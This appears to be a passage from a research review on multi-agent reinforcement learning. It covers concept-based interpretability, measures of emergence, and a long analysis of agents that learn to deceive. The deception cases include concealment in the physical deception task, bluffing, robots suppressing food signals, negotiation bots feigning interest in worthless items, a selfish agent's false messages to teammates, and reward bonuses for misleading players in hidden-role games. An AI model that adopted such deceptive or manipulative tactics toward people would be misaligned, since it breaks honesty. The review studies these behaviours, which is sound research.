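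Grupen's clearest example is a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, where two agents can deliver soup with or without each other's help. In one trained pair, one agent took tomatoes to the pot while the other carried the dishes and the soup. When Grupen overwrote all of each agent's predictions about its partner, the pair's reward collapsed. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and overwriting the same predictions made no difference. In a second kitchen, where the agents had to pass items across a counter that separated them, overwriting brought the reward close to zero for every trained pair.

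Grupen then overwrote the predictions about the partner one at a time. For the pair that shared the work, only the direction the partner was facing mattered. An unusual value might disrupt the network regardless of its meaning, so Grupen repeated the test with values that the agents had often predicted in normal play, and the reward still fell. New agents trained without direction as a concept depended mainly on whether the partner was carrying soup. The original pair was therefore coordinating, but through a single cue, and a partner that turned at different moments would probably have disrupted their coordination.

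The method can also show that a plausible name is wrong. In Clean Up, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. When Grupen overwrote agents' concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, and the two agents also stood idle more and came closer to each other. This could reasonably be taken as evidence that they had been coordinating with each other. Grupen compared the effects of overwriting every concept in every agent and found that agent 1 depended on agent 4, which cleaned the river. There was no connection between agent 1's and agent 2's predictions about each other. Agent 1 used the pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing to time its trips to the new apples. Overwriting either concept disrupted this routine, and agent 1 bumped into agent 2.

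In capture the flag, Grupen used the method to infer agents' roles before checking them on video. Partway through training, one agent's team lost reward when Grupen overwrote that agent's predictions about itself, its own flag or the opponent attacking it, which suggested that the agent was a defender. Its teammate depended on predictions about both flags and all the other players, which suggested that it was an attacker. A recorded game confirmed both roles.

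The test for coordination uses a narrow definition, under which an agent coordinates with another only if it uses information about that other agent. The pursuers with fixed sides coordinated without seeing one another, so they would fail. The two cooks who kept to their own sides might also have coordinated, by learning to divide the kitchen between them. But an agent that uses its partner's position only to avoid bumping into it would pass.

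The method is also limited to concepts that researchers think of and a simulator can supply. During training, a network could get round this limit by storing extra information in its predictions, for instance in the decimal places of a position. Grupen checked for this in Clean Up by replacing all the predictions with the true values. Reward fell only slightly, so the agents were not relying heavily on extra information. A bigger practical obstacle is that the network needs the concept layer from the start, so researchers can't use the method on existing agents such as those from hide-and-seek. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar design to let an expert correct a robot team's mistaken predictions while the team is working.

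### Measuring order

Other researchers try to detect organised behaviour before anyone has named it. Many of their measures use *entropy*, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has 0. One measure, which Yuan and colleagues describe in their survey, subtracts a system's final entropy from the highest entropy it could have, with a correction if the observer changes the level of description. Its inventors tried it on simulated chickens. It measures order even when that order is trivial, so agents stuck in a corner would score highly.

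*Mean information gain* measures how uncertain an observer who knows whether one cell of a grid is occupied would still be about the cell next to it. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi (2025), in *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain*, applied it to simulated walkers that step towards another walker if they can see one and otherwise move at random. Depending on how far the walkers could see and whether they could share a cell, there were four outcomes:

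- When all the walkers ended up in one place, the average was 0.12 bits.
- When they formed clusters that moved back and forth, it was 0.14.
- When they wandered across the grid as a group, it was 0.93.
- When there was no visible pattern, it was 0.98.

The measure separates tidy arrangements from untidy ones, but it gives the coordinated group almost the same score as the disorganised one. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi had to plot the walkers' average position to show the difference clearly.

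*Causal emergence* compares two descriptions of the same system, one detailed and one coarse. According to *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), which extends the theory, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed it in 2013. It occurs when the coarse description has more *effective information*, which measures how much the present state reveals about the next one if all present states are equally likely:

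EI = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂(N·Pᵢⱼ / Σₖ Pₖⱼ)

Here N is the number of states, Pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state i to state j in one step, and Σₖ Pₖⱼ is the sum of the probabilities of reaching j from each state. Terms with a probability of zero count as zero.

Yuan and colleagues use an example with four states, which could describe an agent and a shelter. The agent is either at one of three spots inside the shelter or outside it. If it is inside, it moves to any of the three spots with probability 1/3, including the one it is already at. If it is outside, it stays there. Each sum Σₖ Pₖⱼ is 1, so the calculation is:

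- The nine moves inside the shelter contribute 9 × 1/3 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 1.245.
- Staying outside contributes 1 × log₂ 4 = 2.
- The detailed description therefore has (1.245 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits.
- If we merge the three spots into "inside", there are two states and each always leads to itself, so the coarse description has (1 + 1)/2 = 1 bit.

The coarse description has 0.19 bits more effective information, so there is causal emergence. "Inside" and "outside" predict the agent's next state perfectly, while the exact spot adds only noise. But the same probabilities would describe a seeker shut in a trap, so we can't use the measure to decide whether to call the place a shelter. The result also depends on which states we merge. In another of the survey's examples, a network of four on-off switches, one grouping raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18.

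A newer version avoids choosing a grouping by looking for *synergy*, which is information that the parts provide together but not separately. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of depth perception, which needs both eyes. That paper measured causal emergence inside the networks of reinforcement-learning agents and found that it predicted the agents' final reward. Riedl tested for synergy between agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), where groups of language models proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the groups passed the tests for emergence, and that telling the models to think about the other agents made their joint behaviour more stable.

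Several measures of emergence have been tried, mainly on simulated animals and simple programs. Seth's measure tests whether the past movement of a flock's centre improves predictions of its future movement that are already based on the individual birds. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (Faruque and Ahmed, 2024) tests how far a recording of many moving agents can be compressed. If birds fly at the same velocity, for example, the recording can store one velocity for all of them.

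| Measure | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based order | Simulated chickens and artificial societies |
| Mean information gain | Walkers that follow fixed rules |
| Predictability of a flock's centre | Simulated flocks |
| Compressibility of movement | Simulated flocks, video of birds and cellular automata (grids of cells that follow fixed rules) |
| Effective information | Small models with known probabilities, and layers of neural networks |
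| Synergy | Reinforcement-learning agents' networks and groups of language models |
| Mutual information between actions | Grupen's trained pursuers |

Calculating effective information requires a table of probabilities that researchers can't write down for most trained agents, because the agents' positions vary continuously and many have a memory. Researchers have to estimate the table or simplify the states, and the simplification can affect the result.

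### Reflexes and intentions

Someone who accepts all these measurements can still object to the names, because people who hide, block or trade usually do so intentionally, while a trained network may only be reacting in ways that look the same from outside. For example, Tsutsui and colleagues reproduced an ambush with a few handwritten rules about distance, and a viewer who saw only the video might have thought the agents had planned it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly encourages readers to question human concepts when researchers apply them to groups of AI agents.

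One reply is that a name can be a short way of predicting what an agent will do when something changes, and doesn't have to refer to an intention. Physicists already use "repel" this way. To test whether their particles repelled one another, Bektas and colleagues took 1,000 random arrangements of neighbours, added one particle to each and checked whether the network's output shifted away from it. "Repels" describes that shift without implying that the particle intends it. If researchers can use "hiding" to correctly predict how an agent will respond to a new arrangement of walls and seekers, the name is justified even if the mechanism is a reflex.

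Researchers can test a name for a behaviour by checking a prediction that follows from it, provided the prediction rules out simpler descriptions. An agent that retreats when a seeker approaches might be hiding, or it might just be keeping its distance. Researchers could tell which by turning the seeker around, as long as the agent can observe which way the seeker is facing. A hiding agent could then pass close behind the seeker, while one keeping its distance would still back away.

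To show that a hider takes account of what the seeker knows, researchers need to test it in a situation where what the seeker knows differs from what it can see. Suppose a seeker loses sight of a hider after watching it go behind a box. A hider that responds only to the seeker's current line of sight would stay behind the box, but one that takes account of what the seeker has already seen would move somewhere else.

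## Deception that no reward asked for

Deception usually means that another agent ends up with a false belief and the deceiver gains from it. A hider that stays behind a box does less than this, because it only keeps a seeker from learning where it is. Evolved robots, negotiating programs and agents that exchange messages have all misled others in experiments. But in some well-known cases the reward or the rules made misleading others the best available policy, and it is often unclear whether the other agent formed a false belief or only lacked information.

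### What counts as deceiving

Chelărescu starts from two older definitions of deception. One, from Bond and Robinson (1988), is "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". To apply this to neural-network agents, a researcher has to find a signal and show that it has a meaning that can be false and that sending it usually benefits the sender. Establishing the meaning is hardest, because nobody assigned one. A robot's blue light can falsely signal food only if blue light normally goes with food, or if other robots behave as though it did.

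Whaley (1982) calls deception a "distortion of perceived reality", done either by hiding the truth or by deliberately transmitting something false. This definition is much broader than ones that require a signal. Hide-and-seek agents that shut themselves in a shelter could count as deceivers under it, even though the seekers may have no false beliefs about where the hiders are.

Ward and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the deceiver to intend the false belief. They state it in structural causal games, which are diagrams of how decisions, chance events and payoffs affect one another. Researchers can't read intentions from a network's parameters, so for a trained agent, intention has to mean the reason the policy contains the behaviour. One test is to retrain the agent with a partner that always knows the truth. If the behaviour no longer appears, the partner's false belief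 was probably the reason for it, but if it still appears, the false belief was a side effect.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey that covers language models and other AI agents, sets intention aside. It calls a signal deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could.
- That action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's.

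The last condition still attributes a belief to the sender, which is awkward in a definition meant to avoid mental states. With simple agents, we can use the sender's observation instead. A robot at the food has observed the food, and a robot that follows a light away from it acts as if the food were at the light.

The condition about rational responses excludes a case that resembles deception. Gleave and colleagues' blockers lay on the ground in poses that made a runner fall over. The fall benefited the blocker, but it wasn't a rational response to any belief about the blocker's position or next move.

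Deception is not always emergent. A designer can train it in, for example by rewarding an agent whenever its opponent guesses wrong. In other games the reward is only for winning, but the rules make some deception part of every good strategy. Deception is most informative when an agent is rewarded only for its own success and could also succeed honestly, because neither the reward nor the rules required it to deceive.

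### Paid to keep an adversary guessing

The best-known task with "deception" in its name, the physical deception task of Lowe and colleagues, uses its reward to train agents to deceive. Two or four agents share a flat world with an equal number of landmarks, one of which is the target. The agents know which landmark is the target, but a lone adversary does not. The agents' reward rises as the nearest of them approaches the target and falls as the adversary approaches it. Their best plan is to spread out over all the landmarks so that their positions don't reveal the target.

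Lowe and colleagues compared their method, which trains agents centrally using shared information, with a standard algorithm that trains each agent separately. The table shows how often each side came close to the target.

| Agents' training | Adversary's training | Two landmarks: agents / adversary | Four landmarks: agents / adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Shared information | 94.4% / 39.2% | 81.5% / 28.3% |
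| Shared information | Separate | 92.2% / 16.4% | 69.6% / 19.8% |
| Separate | Shared information | 68.9% / 59.0% | 35.7% / 32.1% |
| Separate | Separate | 74.7% / 38.6% | 18.4% / 35.8% |

The paper's text describes the 94% as the share of cases in which the agents covered all the landmarks and so deceived the adversary. But in its results table, the figure is how often the agents got near the target, which they could also do without deceiving anyone. The adversary's figures are more relevant. An adversary choosing a landmark at random would find the target 50% of the time with two landmarks and 25% with four. Against the best-trained agents, the best-trained adversary found it 39.2% and 28.3% of the time, so with four landmarks it did about as well as guessing.

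That is good evidence of concealment but not of a false belief, because an adversary that hovers between two landmarks also scores below 50%. In one example with separately trained agents, one agent headed straight for the target, the adversary followed it, and the other agent wandered off. Training with shared information stopped the agents from revealing the target in this way.

Some of the concealment may have depended on a familiar opponent. An adversary trained as a set of policies spent an average of 5.55 time steps at the target, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with one policy. Its average was 4.44 against agents that had also trained as a set.

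Lowe and colleagues' *covert communication* task rewards secrecy just as directly. A speaker sends one of two messages to a partner with whom it shares a random key, and both lose reward if an eavesdropper reconstructs the message. When all three were trained on shared information, the partner identified the message 96.5% of the time and the eavesdropper 52.1%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing. The eavesdropper is left uncertain rather than misled, so this too is hiding in Whaley's sense.

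Later researchers have used physical deception as a test of learning algorithms. *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2023) reports an average return of about 47 for its own method and −0.4 for the method of Lowe and colleagues. A higher return can come from getting closer to the target or from keeping the adversary away, so it is a poor measure of deception.

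### Why good poker players bluff

Poker rewards players for winning chips, not for misleading opponents, but honest play still wins fewer chips than play that includes some bluffing. In a simplified version, the pot is worth 1, and player A is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. Only A knows which. A may bet 1, and player B must then either fold or put in 1 to see A's hand.

1. Suppose A bets only with winning hands. B can safely fold whenever A bets, so A collects the pot half the time and averages 0.5.
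2. Now suppose A also bets with half of the losing hands. A bets in 75% of hands, and one bet in three is a bluff.
3. If B always folds, A collects the pot in 75% of hands and averages 0.75.
4. If B always calls, A wins 2 with the winning hands and loses 1 on each bluff. The average is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

Bluffing at this rate raises A's average by half, and B can't prevent it, so a learning program that plays the game well will bluff. According to Chelărescu, researchers have had great success in games with hidden information using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that repeatedly adjusts a strategy according to how much better the alternatives would have done. Such a program can discover when and how often to bluff, but the rules of poker already make bluffing part of good play. The same is true of Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's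 pieces, so a player can advance a weak piece as if it were strong.

It is less clear that a well-balanced bluff deceives. B should put the chance that A has a winning hand at 1/2 before the bet and 2/3 after it. When A is bluffing, the bet moves B's estimate away from the truth, to A's benefit, which fits Bond and Robinson's definition. But if B knows how often A bluffs, the estimate is correct on average, since two bets in three come from winning hands. The test in *AI Deception* is whether signals "systematically induce false beliefs", and by that standard B is uncertain but not deceived, although an opponent that underestimates how often A bluffs would be.

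### Robots that misled one another about food

In a set of experiments on evolved robots, deception was neither rewarded nor built into the rules. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed ten small tracked robots in an arena 3 metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every 50 milliseconds during a one-minute trial, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

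Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Producing the light carried no penalty, but attracting other robots could put a robot at a disadvantage, because only eight fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away. A small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled the robot's two tracks and its light. The networks did not learn during a robot's life. The researchers ran 100 groups at a time in a physics-based simulator, selected the best 20%, and recombined and mutated their genomes for 500 generations.

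The kind of signalling that evolved depended on how the researchers formed and selected the groups. When they made the robots in each group identical and selected whole groups by their combined score, honest signalling evolved in all 20 repetitions. Robots lit up near the food in 12 repetitions and near the poison in the other 8. Signalling near the food gave a higher average score (260) than signalling near the poison (197).

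When the researchers selected unrelated robots individually, every repetition produced robots that tended to light up away from the food. In 17 of the 20 repetitions, other robots were still attracted to blue light. The groups also collected less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. This shortfall is the strongest evidence that the lights misled robots, since lights that others ignored would not have reduced the amount of food collected.

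Floreano and colleagues suggest why the robots kept following a bad signal. At first, robots flashed at random. Since successful robots gathered at the food, more of the flashes came from there, and approaching blue light was a good way to find it. Once the others followed the light, a robot that flashed away from the food faced less competition there. Robots forced to flash at random in a separate experiment did evolve an attraction to blue light, as this explanation predicts. In the main experiment, the attraction declined over the last 200 generations.

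Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the same process in more detail. They measured how well the direction of blue light predicted the direction of food, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46 as robots stopped flashing near the food. The score remained higher in a control experiment where flashing stayed random. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near the food.

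The robots never stopped flashing completely, though, and 11.2% still flashed more than half the time when they were near food. Mitri and colleagues' explanation is that as robots flash less at the food, blue light becomes a less reliable sign of food, and other robots follow it less. A robot that does flash there then attracts fewer competitors and loses less by doing so, so selection against flashing weakens before the behaviour has disappeared.

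The 2007 paper describes robots that lit up away from the food as sending a deceptive signal. The 2009 paper describes a similar pattern, in which robots went dark near the food, as suppressing information. The later data favour suppression. Flashing became rarer overall and fell furthest near the food, so the lights elsewhere look more like a remnant of the original random flashing than a false announcement. In Whaley's terms, the robots mainly hid what was true, though the remaining lights could still mislead other robots.

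The deception is emergent under the working definition because the score depended only on food and poison. It didn't require a representation of another robot's beliefs, since the network had only 30 connections and a brief memory of touching food or poison. But selection produced the deception over generations, without any individual robot learning that misleading others was beneficial, so we can't conclude from the experiment that reinforcement learning would produce the same result.

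### Asking for things that are worth nothing

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train programs to negotiate in English. Two negotiators divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each type of item is worth a different amount to each negotiator, but the full set is worth 10 to both. Neither can see the other's values, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

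The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One program then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and adjusted its messages according to the points it won. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the language drifted away from English when both learned. They also had the program plan by proposing ten possible messages, simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sending the one with the highest average score.

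Against people, who took the programs for other people, the results were as follows. The scores count failed negotiations as 0.

| Training | Program's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| All three | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which a program first showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave it up as a concession. In their example, only the two hats had any value for the program. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else, including four worthless books. When the person refused, the program asked for just the hats. The person accepted and got 6 points, while the program got the full 10.

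The reward didn't specify this tactic, and the agents could also have negotiated honestly. The tactic can work because a negotiator who gives something up seems to deserve something in return. Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive", and they note that the people in the training data were generally honest.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper doesn't report how often the tactic occurred, or whether it occurred more often than in the program that had only learned to imitate. Asking for nearly everything is also a natural opening bid, so a program that starts high and then retreats will sometimes begin by asking for worthless items, whether or not this affects what the other person thinks. Researchers could test the conclusion by comparing how often each program asks for items it values at 0, and checking whether it gets better deals when it does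 than when it asks for the valuable items straight away.

The program trained with all three methods had another habit that was at least as misleading. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues list this as a language error. They suggest that the program was exploiting a pattern in the data, where messages that begin this way usually come at the end of a negotiation, so its simulated partner rarely bargained any further. Real people found it frustrating. The false signal helped the program in its simulations, yet the researchers described it as a mistake, which suggests that whether people call a tactic "deception" depends a lot on whether it looks clever.

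### Messages from one selfish agent

It is hard to say what the other side believed in the negotiation, but agents that exchange numbers through a built-in channel are easier to examine. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of agents to explore a grid or to find paths through it. Each agent encoded its observation as a list of numbers and sent the list to nearby agents, and training maximised the team's total reward.

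Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member with a newcomer that was rewarded only for its own success, and trained it while the others' policies stayed fixed. It got no extra reward for sending false messages or harming the team. They expected it to lie when the agents were competing for limited rewards. For example, if only the first agent to visit each cell of a grid is rewarded, the newcomer can keep others away from unvisited cells by sending a message that suggests the region has already been explored.

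They report that the newcomer learned manipulative messages that let it do significantly better than the cooperative team. To interpret the messages, they trained another network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observation from its message. Researchers can feed the newcomer's messages to this network and compare the observations they would normally stand for with what the newcomer actually observed. This gives "false" a definite meaning, which it lacks in the physical deception task and the negotiations.

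The learning rule made manipulation easier to find than the reward alone suggests. It changes the newcomer's parameters θₙ in the direction

g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ ],

where πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given everyone's observations z, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θₙ, and Aₙ measures how much better than expected things went for the newcomer. The sum covers every agent in the group. If a teammate turns away from an unexplored region and the newcomer then does well, the rule works out how to change the newcomer's messages so that the teammate turns away more often. An agent without this access would have to discover the effect by sending messages and waiting to see what happened.

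The newcomer's teammates were also easy to deceive. They had learned to communicate in a group where every message was sincere, and their policies could not change while the newcomer learned to exploit them. Sending false messages to such teammates is the best strategy whenever the agents compete for the same rewards. The robots' attraction to blue light, by contrast, weakened as the light became less reliable. The newcomer's result is therefore better evidence that trusting agents are vulnerable than that deception can last among agents that all keep learning.

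### When agents can reward one another

Chelărescu's 2021 review does not claim that MARL had ignored deception. It cites four earlier studies, including one in which a group of agents learned to deceive an adversary, and makes a narrower point. Those studies usually gave agents limited influence over one another. Deception remained largely unexplored where agents can directly change each other's rewards, which the review calls social learning. In such a system, agent j's reward might be

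rⱼ = (reward from the environment) + Σᵢ (reward that agent i gives to j).

Researchers had introduced such rewards to help agents cooperate. Chelărescu warns that an agent could also use them selfishly in Harvest, the orchard game where apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The agent could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples.

Whether that is deception depends on the details. Suppose agent B usually picks 10 apples in one corner. Agent A gives B a reward of 12 per episode for staying out, and picks the 10 apples itself. B has fewer apples but a higher total reward, so A has bribed it without deceiving it. Now suppose A stops giving the reward once B has learned to stay away. B's critic still predicts the reward of 12, so B stays out and loses 10 per episode until further training corrects the estimate. B then has something like a false belief,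 and A benefits from it.

Subtracting each gift from the giver's own reward wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Chelărescu reports that the subtraction gave the best results in one study of gifts. In the example, A would then lose 2 per episode while it was giving, but gain 10 in every later episode in which B stayed away. The review gives no experiment in which an agent learned such a trick. Its evidence is mainly studies in which researchers improved cooperation and mentioned the risk of exploitation.

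The review also cites a StarCraft II study in which manipulating one agent's observations reduced its team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%. This shows how much damage false information can do, but the false information came from an attack on the team's inputs, not from an agent that had learned to mislead the others in ordinary play.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeats Chelărescu's point that earlier studies typically gave agents little capacity to influence one another. The paper's own system uses language models, but it also describes newer learning methods in which one agent influences another by controlling what the other observes. Some of this influence works without creating false beliefs. Suppose a professor has 10 strong students and 20 weak ones, and an employer hires anyone at least 50% likely to be strong. Honest letters get 10 students hired. If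 the professor recommends all the strong students and 10 of the weak ones, and the employer knows this but can't tell them apart, it hires all 20 because it correctly judges each to be 50% likely to be strong.

Li and colleagues also cite methods that train an agent to reveal more or less about its goal or role through its behaviour. If the training objective favours revealing less, any concealment is trained in, as it was in the physical deception task. Rescue the General, a hidden-role game from the same year as Chelărescu's review, tests deception more directly.

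### Feints in simulated bodies

The evolved robots show that deception can arise in a physics-based world. Floreano and colleagues' simulator modelled the movements of real robots, and when they transferred the evolved networks to physical robots, the robots behaved the same way. However, the networks were evolved rather than trained by reinforcement learning, and the misleading signal was a light rather than a body movement.

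The closest examples from reinforcement learning in a detailed physical simulation are the wrestler's sidestep and the kicker's quick movements left and right, which Bansal and colleagues described as fooling the opponent. Neither agent was rewarded specifically for the opponent's mistakes, and a kicker can score without a feint. If the description is right, these are emergent deceptions carried out entirely through movement. But the kicker might also have been lining up its shot, and the selected videos aren't enough to tell.

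Researchers could separate the two explanations by hiding the kicker from the goalkeeper, as Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from their runner, while leaving the ball visible. If the kicker's movements mislead the goalkeeper, it should save more shots when it can't see the kicker. If it saves fewer, the movements were helping it predict where the ball would go.

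## Hidden-role games as a direct test of deception

A feint lasts only a moment, and it is hard to establish what the goalkeeper expected during it. In a hidden-role game, a player can hold a false belief about which side another player is on, and that fact stays fixed for the whole game. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual form, in which an uninformed majority plays against a smaller, informed group hidden among it. Well-known examples include Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us. Researchers can train each player's network to predict the other players' roles, then compare the predictions with the actual roles.

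*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) tested whether agents in such a game learn to deceive without being rewarded for it. Agents in only one of the game's three roles did. A player rewarded for misleading the others did so and also scored better. This result doesn't explain why the player hadn't learned to mislead them without the extra reward.

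### Rescue the General

The game, Rescue the General, has six players: one red, one green and four blue. The blue players try to rescue a general, and the red player tries to kill the general first. The green player belongs to neither team. Nobody can see another player's role, so blue players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) later used the same game and describes its controls. Players move around a map of 32 × 32 squares and see only the area near them. They can shoot, and they can use an "act" command on the general and other objects. The same command starts a vote when a player is near a dead body or a voting button.

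The rules allow a red player to deceive the others but don't require it. It could, for example, walk with the blue players as if it were searching for the general too, and shoot only when they had found him, or it could ignore the others and race to the general.

Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. In the first, all players earned only the game's own rewards. In the second, the red player also earned a bonus for misleading the other players. In half of the training games, the program removed one player at the start, so players could not rely on the usual mix of roles.

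### A bonus for misleading

The bonus, which Aitchison and colleagues call *Bayesian belief manipulation*, depends on how much an action reveals about the player's role. For an action a,

ρ = π_true(a) / Σ_z b(z) π_z(a), and bonus = −log ρ.

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a, and π_true(a) is that probability for the player's real role. The observer assigns probability b(z) to the player having role z. The denominator is therefore how likely the action looks to the observer, who is unsure of the role.

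Suppose an observer knows only the mix of roles, so its beliefs about a red player are 1/6 red, 1/6 green and 4/6 blue. The red player either shoots at a blue player or walks beside one, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Shoots | Walks beside |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if red | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability if green | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability if blue | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average weighted by beliefs | 0.183 | 0.233 |
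| ρ | 3.27 | 0.43 |
| Bonus | −1.19 | +0.85 |
| New belief that the player is red | 55% | 7% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the observer's belief in the true role by ρ. Shooting raises that belief from 17% to 55% and brings a penalty, while walking beside a blue player lowers it to 7% and brings a reward.

The red player has no access to the observer's beliefs, so its network has to estimate them, including what the observer thinks the red player can see. If a red player walks away from the general, an observer will probably conclude that the player isn't red if it thinks the player saw the general, but will learn much less if it thinks the player didn't.

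This second estimate matters because a red player can't earn a positive bonus on average if the observer correctly models how each role behaves and what the red player can see. Suppose the red player in the table does something else in the remaining 30% of cases, and green and blue players do that 80% and 60% of the time. Its bonus for that action is about +0.67, and its average over all three actions is 0.6 × (−1.19) + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ −0.43. Its best option is to behave exactly as the observer predicts an average player would, which conceals its role perfectly and raises the average to 0. For a positive average, the observer has to be wrong about something, such as what the red player has seen.

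### What the bonus changed

The red player's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 when it had the bonus for misleading others, but red still did badly in the game.

Blue players' predictions provide more direct evidence of deception. Blue players predicted roles better than a naive guess based on how many players have each role when the red player had no bonus, but worse than that guess when it had the bonus. Concealment alone would have made their predictions no worse than the naive guess, so the red player's behaviour seems to have given them false beliefs. Lowe and colleagues could not show this in the physical deception task, where the adversary may only have been uncertain.

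Their predictions probably also lagged behind changes in the red player's behaviour. A network that had fully adapted to a deceptive red player could always make the naive guess, so it shouldn't do worse than that guess for long.

The deception isn't emergent in the working sense, though, because the bonus specifies it. Other researchers have since tried similar rewards. For example, *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies one to the physical deception task.

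The group without the bonus is the better test of emergence. Aitchison and colleagues report that its red and blue players did not learn to deceive, but its green player did. Taken at face value, this shows that agents can learn to deceive without being rewarded for it. However, the formula counts any action that makes a role less obvious as deceptive, whatever the reason for it. The green player may have looked like a blue player only because its own task took it to the same places. Retraining it among players who always know its role would help test this explanation.

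### Worth little or hard to learn

Aitchison and colleagues suggest two reasons why the red player didn't learn to deceive without the bonus. Deception may have been worth little in this game, or it may have been too hard to learn.

Hiding their role would help red players little if blue players rarely acted on their suspicions. The agents never learned to use the vote, which removed one of the main ways being recognised could hurt a red player. Blue players could still shoot a suspect, but a quick red player might reach the general before being stopped.

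Deception is also likely to be hard to learn. A red player has to act like a blue one for many steps before it gains anything, and a single early shot can give it away. Acting blue doesn't help until blue players have learned to treat suspects differently. Early in training they haven't, so the red player learns to play openly and may never try anything else.

The scores give some support to the view that deception was hard to learn. If the red player did better in the game with the bonus, then a better policy existed, and ordinary training had failed to find it. But each red player trained with its own blue players, so the bonus group may have had weaker opponents. The bonus could also have helped in some other way, such as by discouraging wasteful shooting. Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

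- Researchers could remove the bonus partway through training and continue with the game's rewards alone. If the red player kept deceiving, deception was worth something and the difficulty was finding it. If it stopped, deception was probably worth little.
- They could match the red players from both groups against the same blue teams, first with roles hidden and then with roles visible. An advantage that disappeared when roles were visible would have come from deception.
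- They could train blue players in advance to vote out or shoot suspects, and then train a red player against them without a bonus. If it learned to deceive, the original blue players had given it too little reason to.

### Voting out an impostor

Agents did learn to vote in a similar game, *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), which puts four "crewmates" and one "impostor" on a spaceship. Crewmates collect fuel and deliver it to a central room. The impostor, which knows everyone's role, can freeze a crewmate for the rest of the game with a short-range beam.

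A vote begins when another crewmate sees the beam, or after 200 steps without a vote. Voting lasts 25 steps, during which players can only vote or abstain. Everyone can see the votes and change their own. A player with at least half of the final votes goes to jail. The crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active.

Each winner gets +4 and each loser −4, and crewmates also get 0.25 for picking up or delivering fuel. A successful freeze gives the impostor +1 and its victim −1, but none of these rewards is for deception.

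Kopparapu and colleagues helped the crewmates to detect the impostor instead. During training only, the critic received every player's role and distance, and the network had the additional task of predicting roles. Over ten runs, training settled into three patterns:

| Usual way of winning | Runs |
|---|---|
| The impostor freezes the crewmates | 5 |
| The crewmates vote out the impostor | 3 |
| The crewmates deliver the fuel | 2 |

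In ten runs with ordinary agents that lacked this help, the impostor always learned to win by freezing. Kopparapu and colleagues call the three patterns equilibria but say that they are not Nash equilibria, because one side became so effective that the other had little chance to learn a response. The researchers also chose the game's settings to produce a wide variety of strategies, so the patterns show what can happen but not what is typical.

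The clearest sign of concealment is that some impostors froze only isolated crewmates, which avoids witnesses and therefore a vote. Hiding in this way doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. Kopparapu and colleagues also found that in the runs crewmates went on to win, they learned early to identify the impostor, but by the end crewmates' predictions were about equally good in all three patterns. The researchers attribute this to the impostors improving, though crewmates in the other runs may also have caught up.

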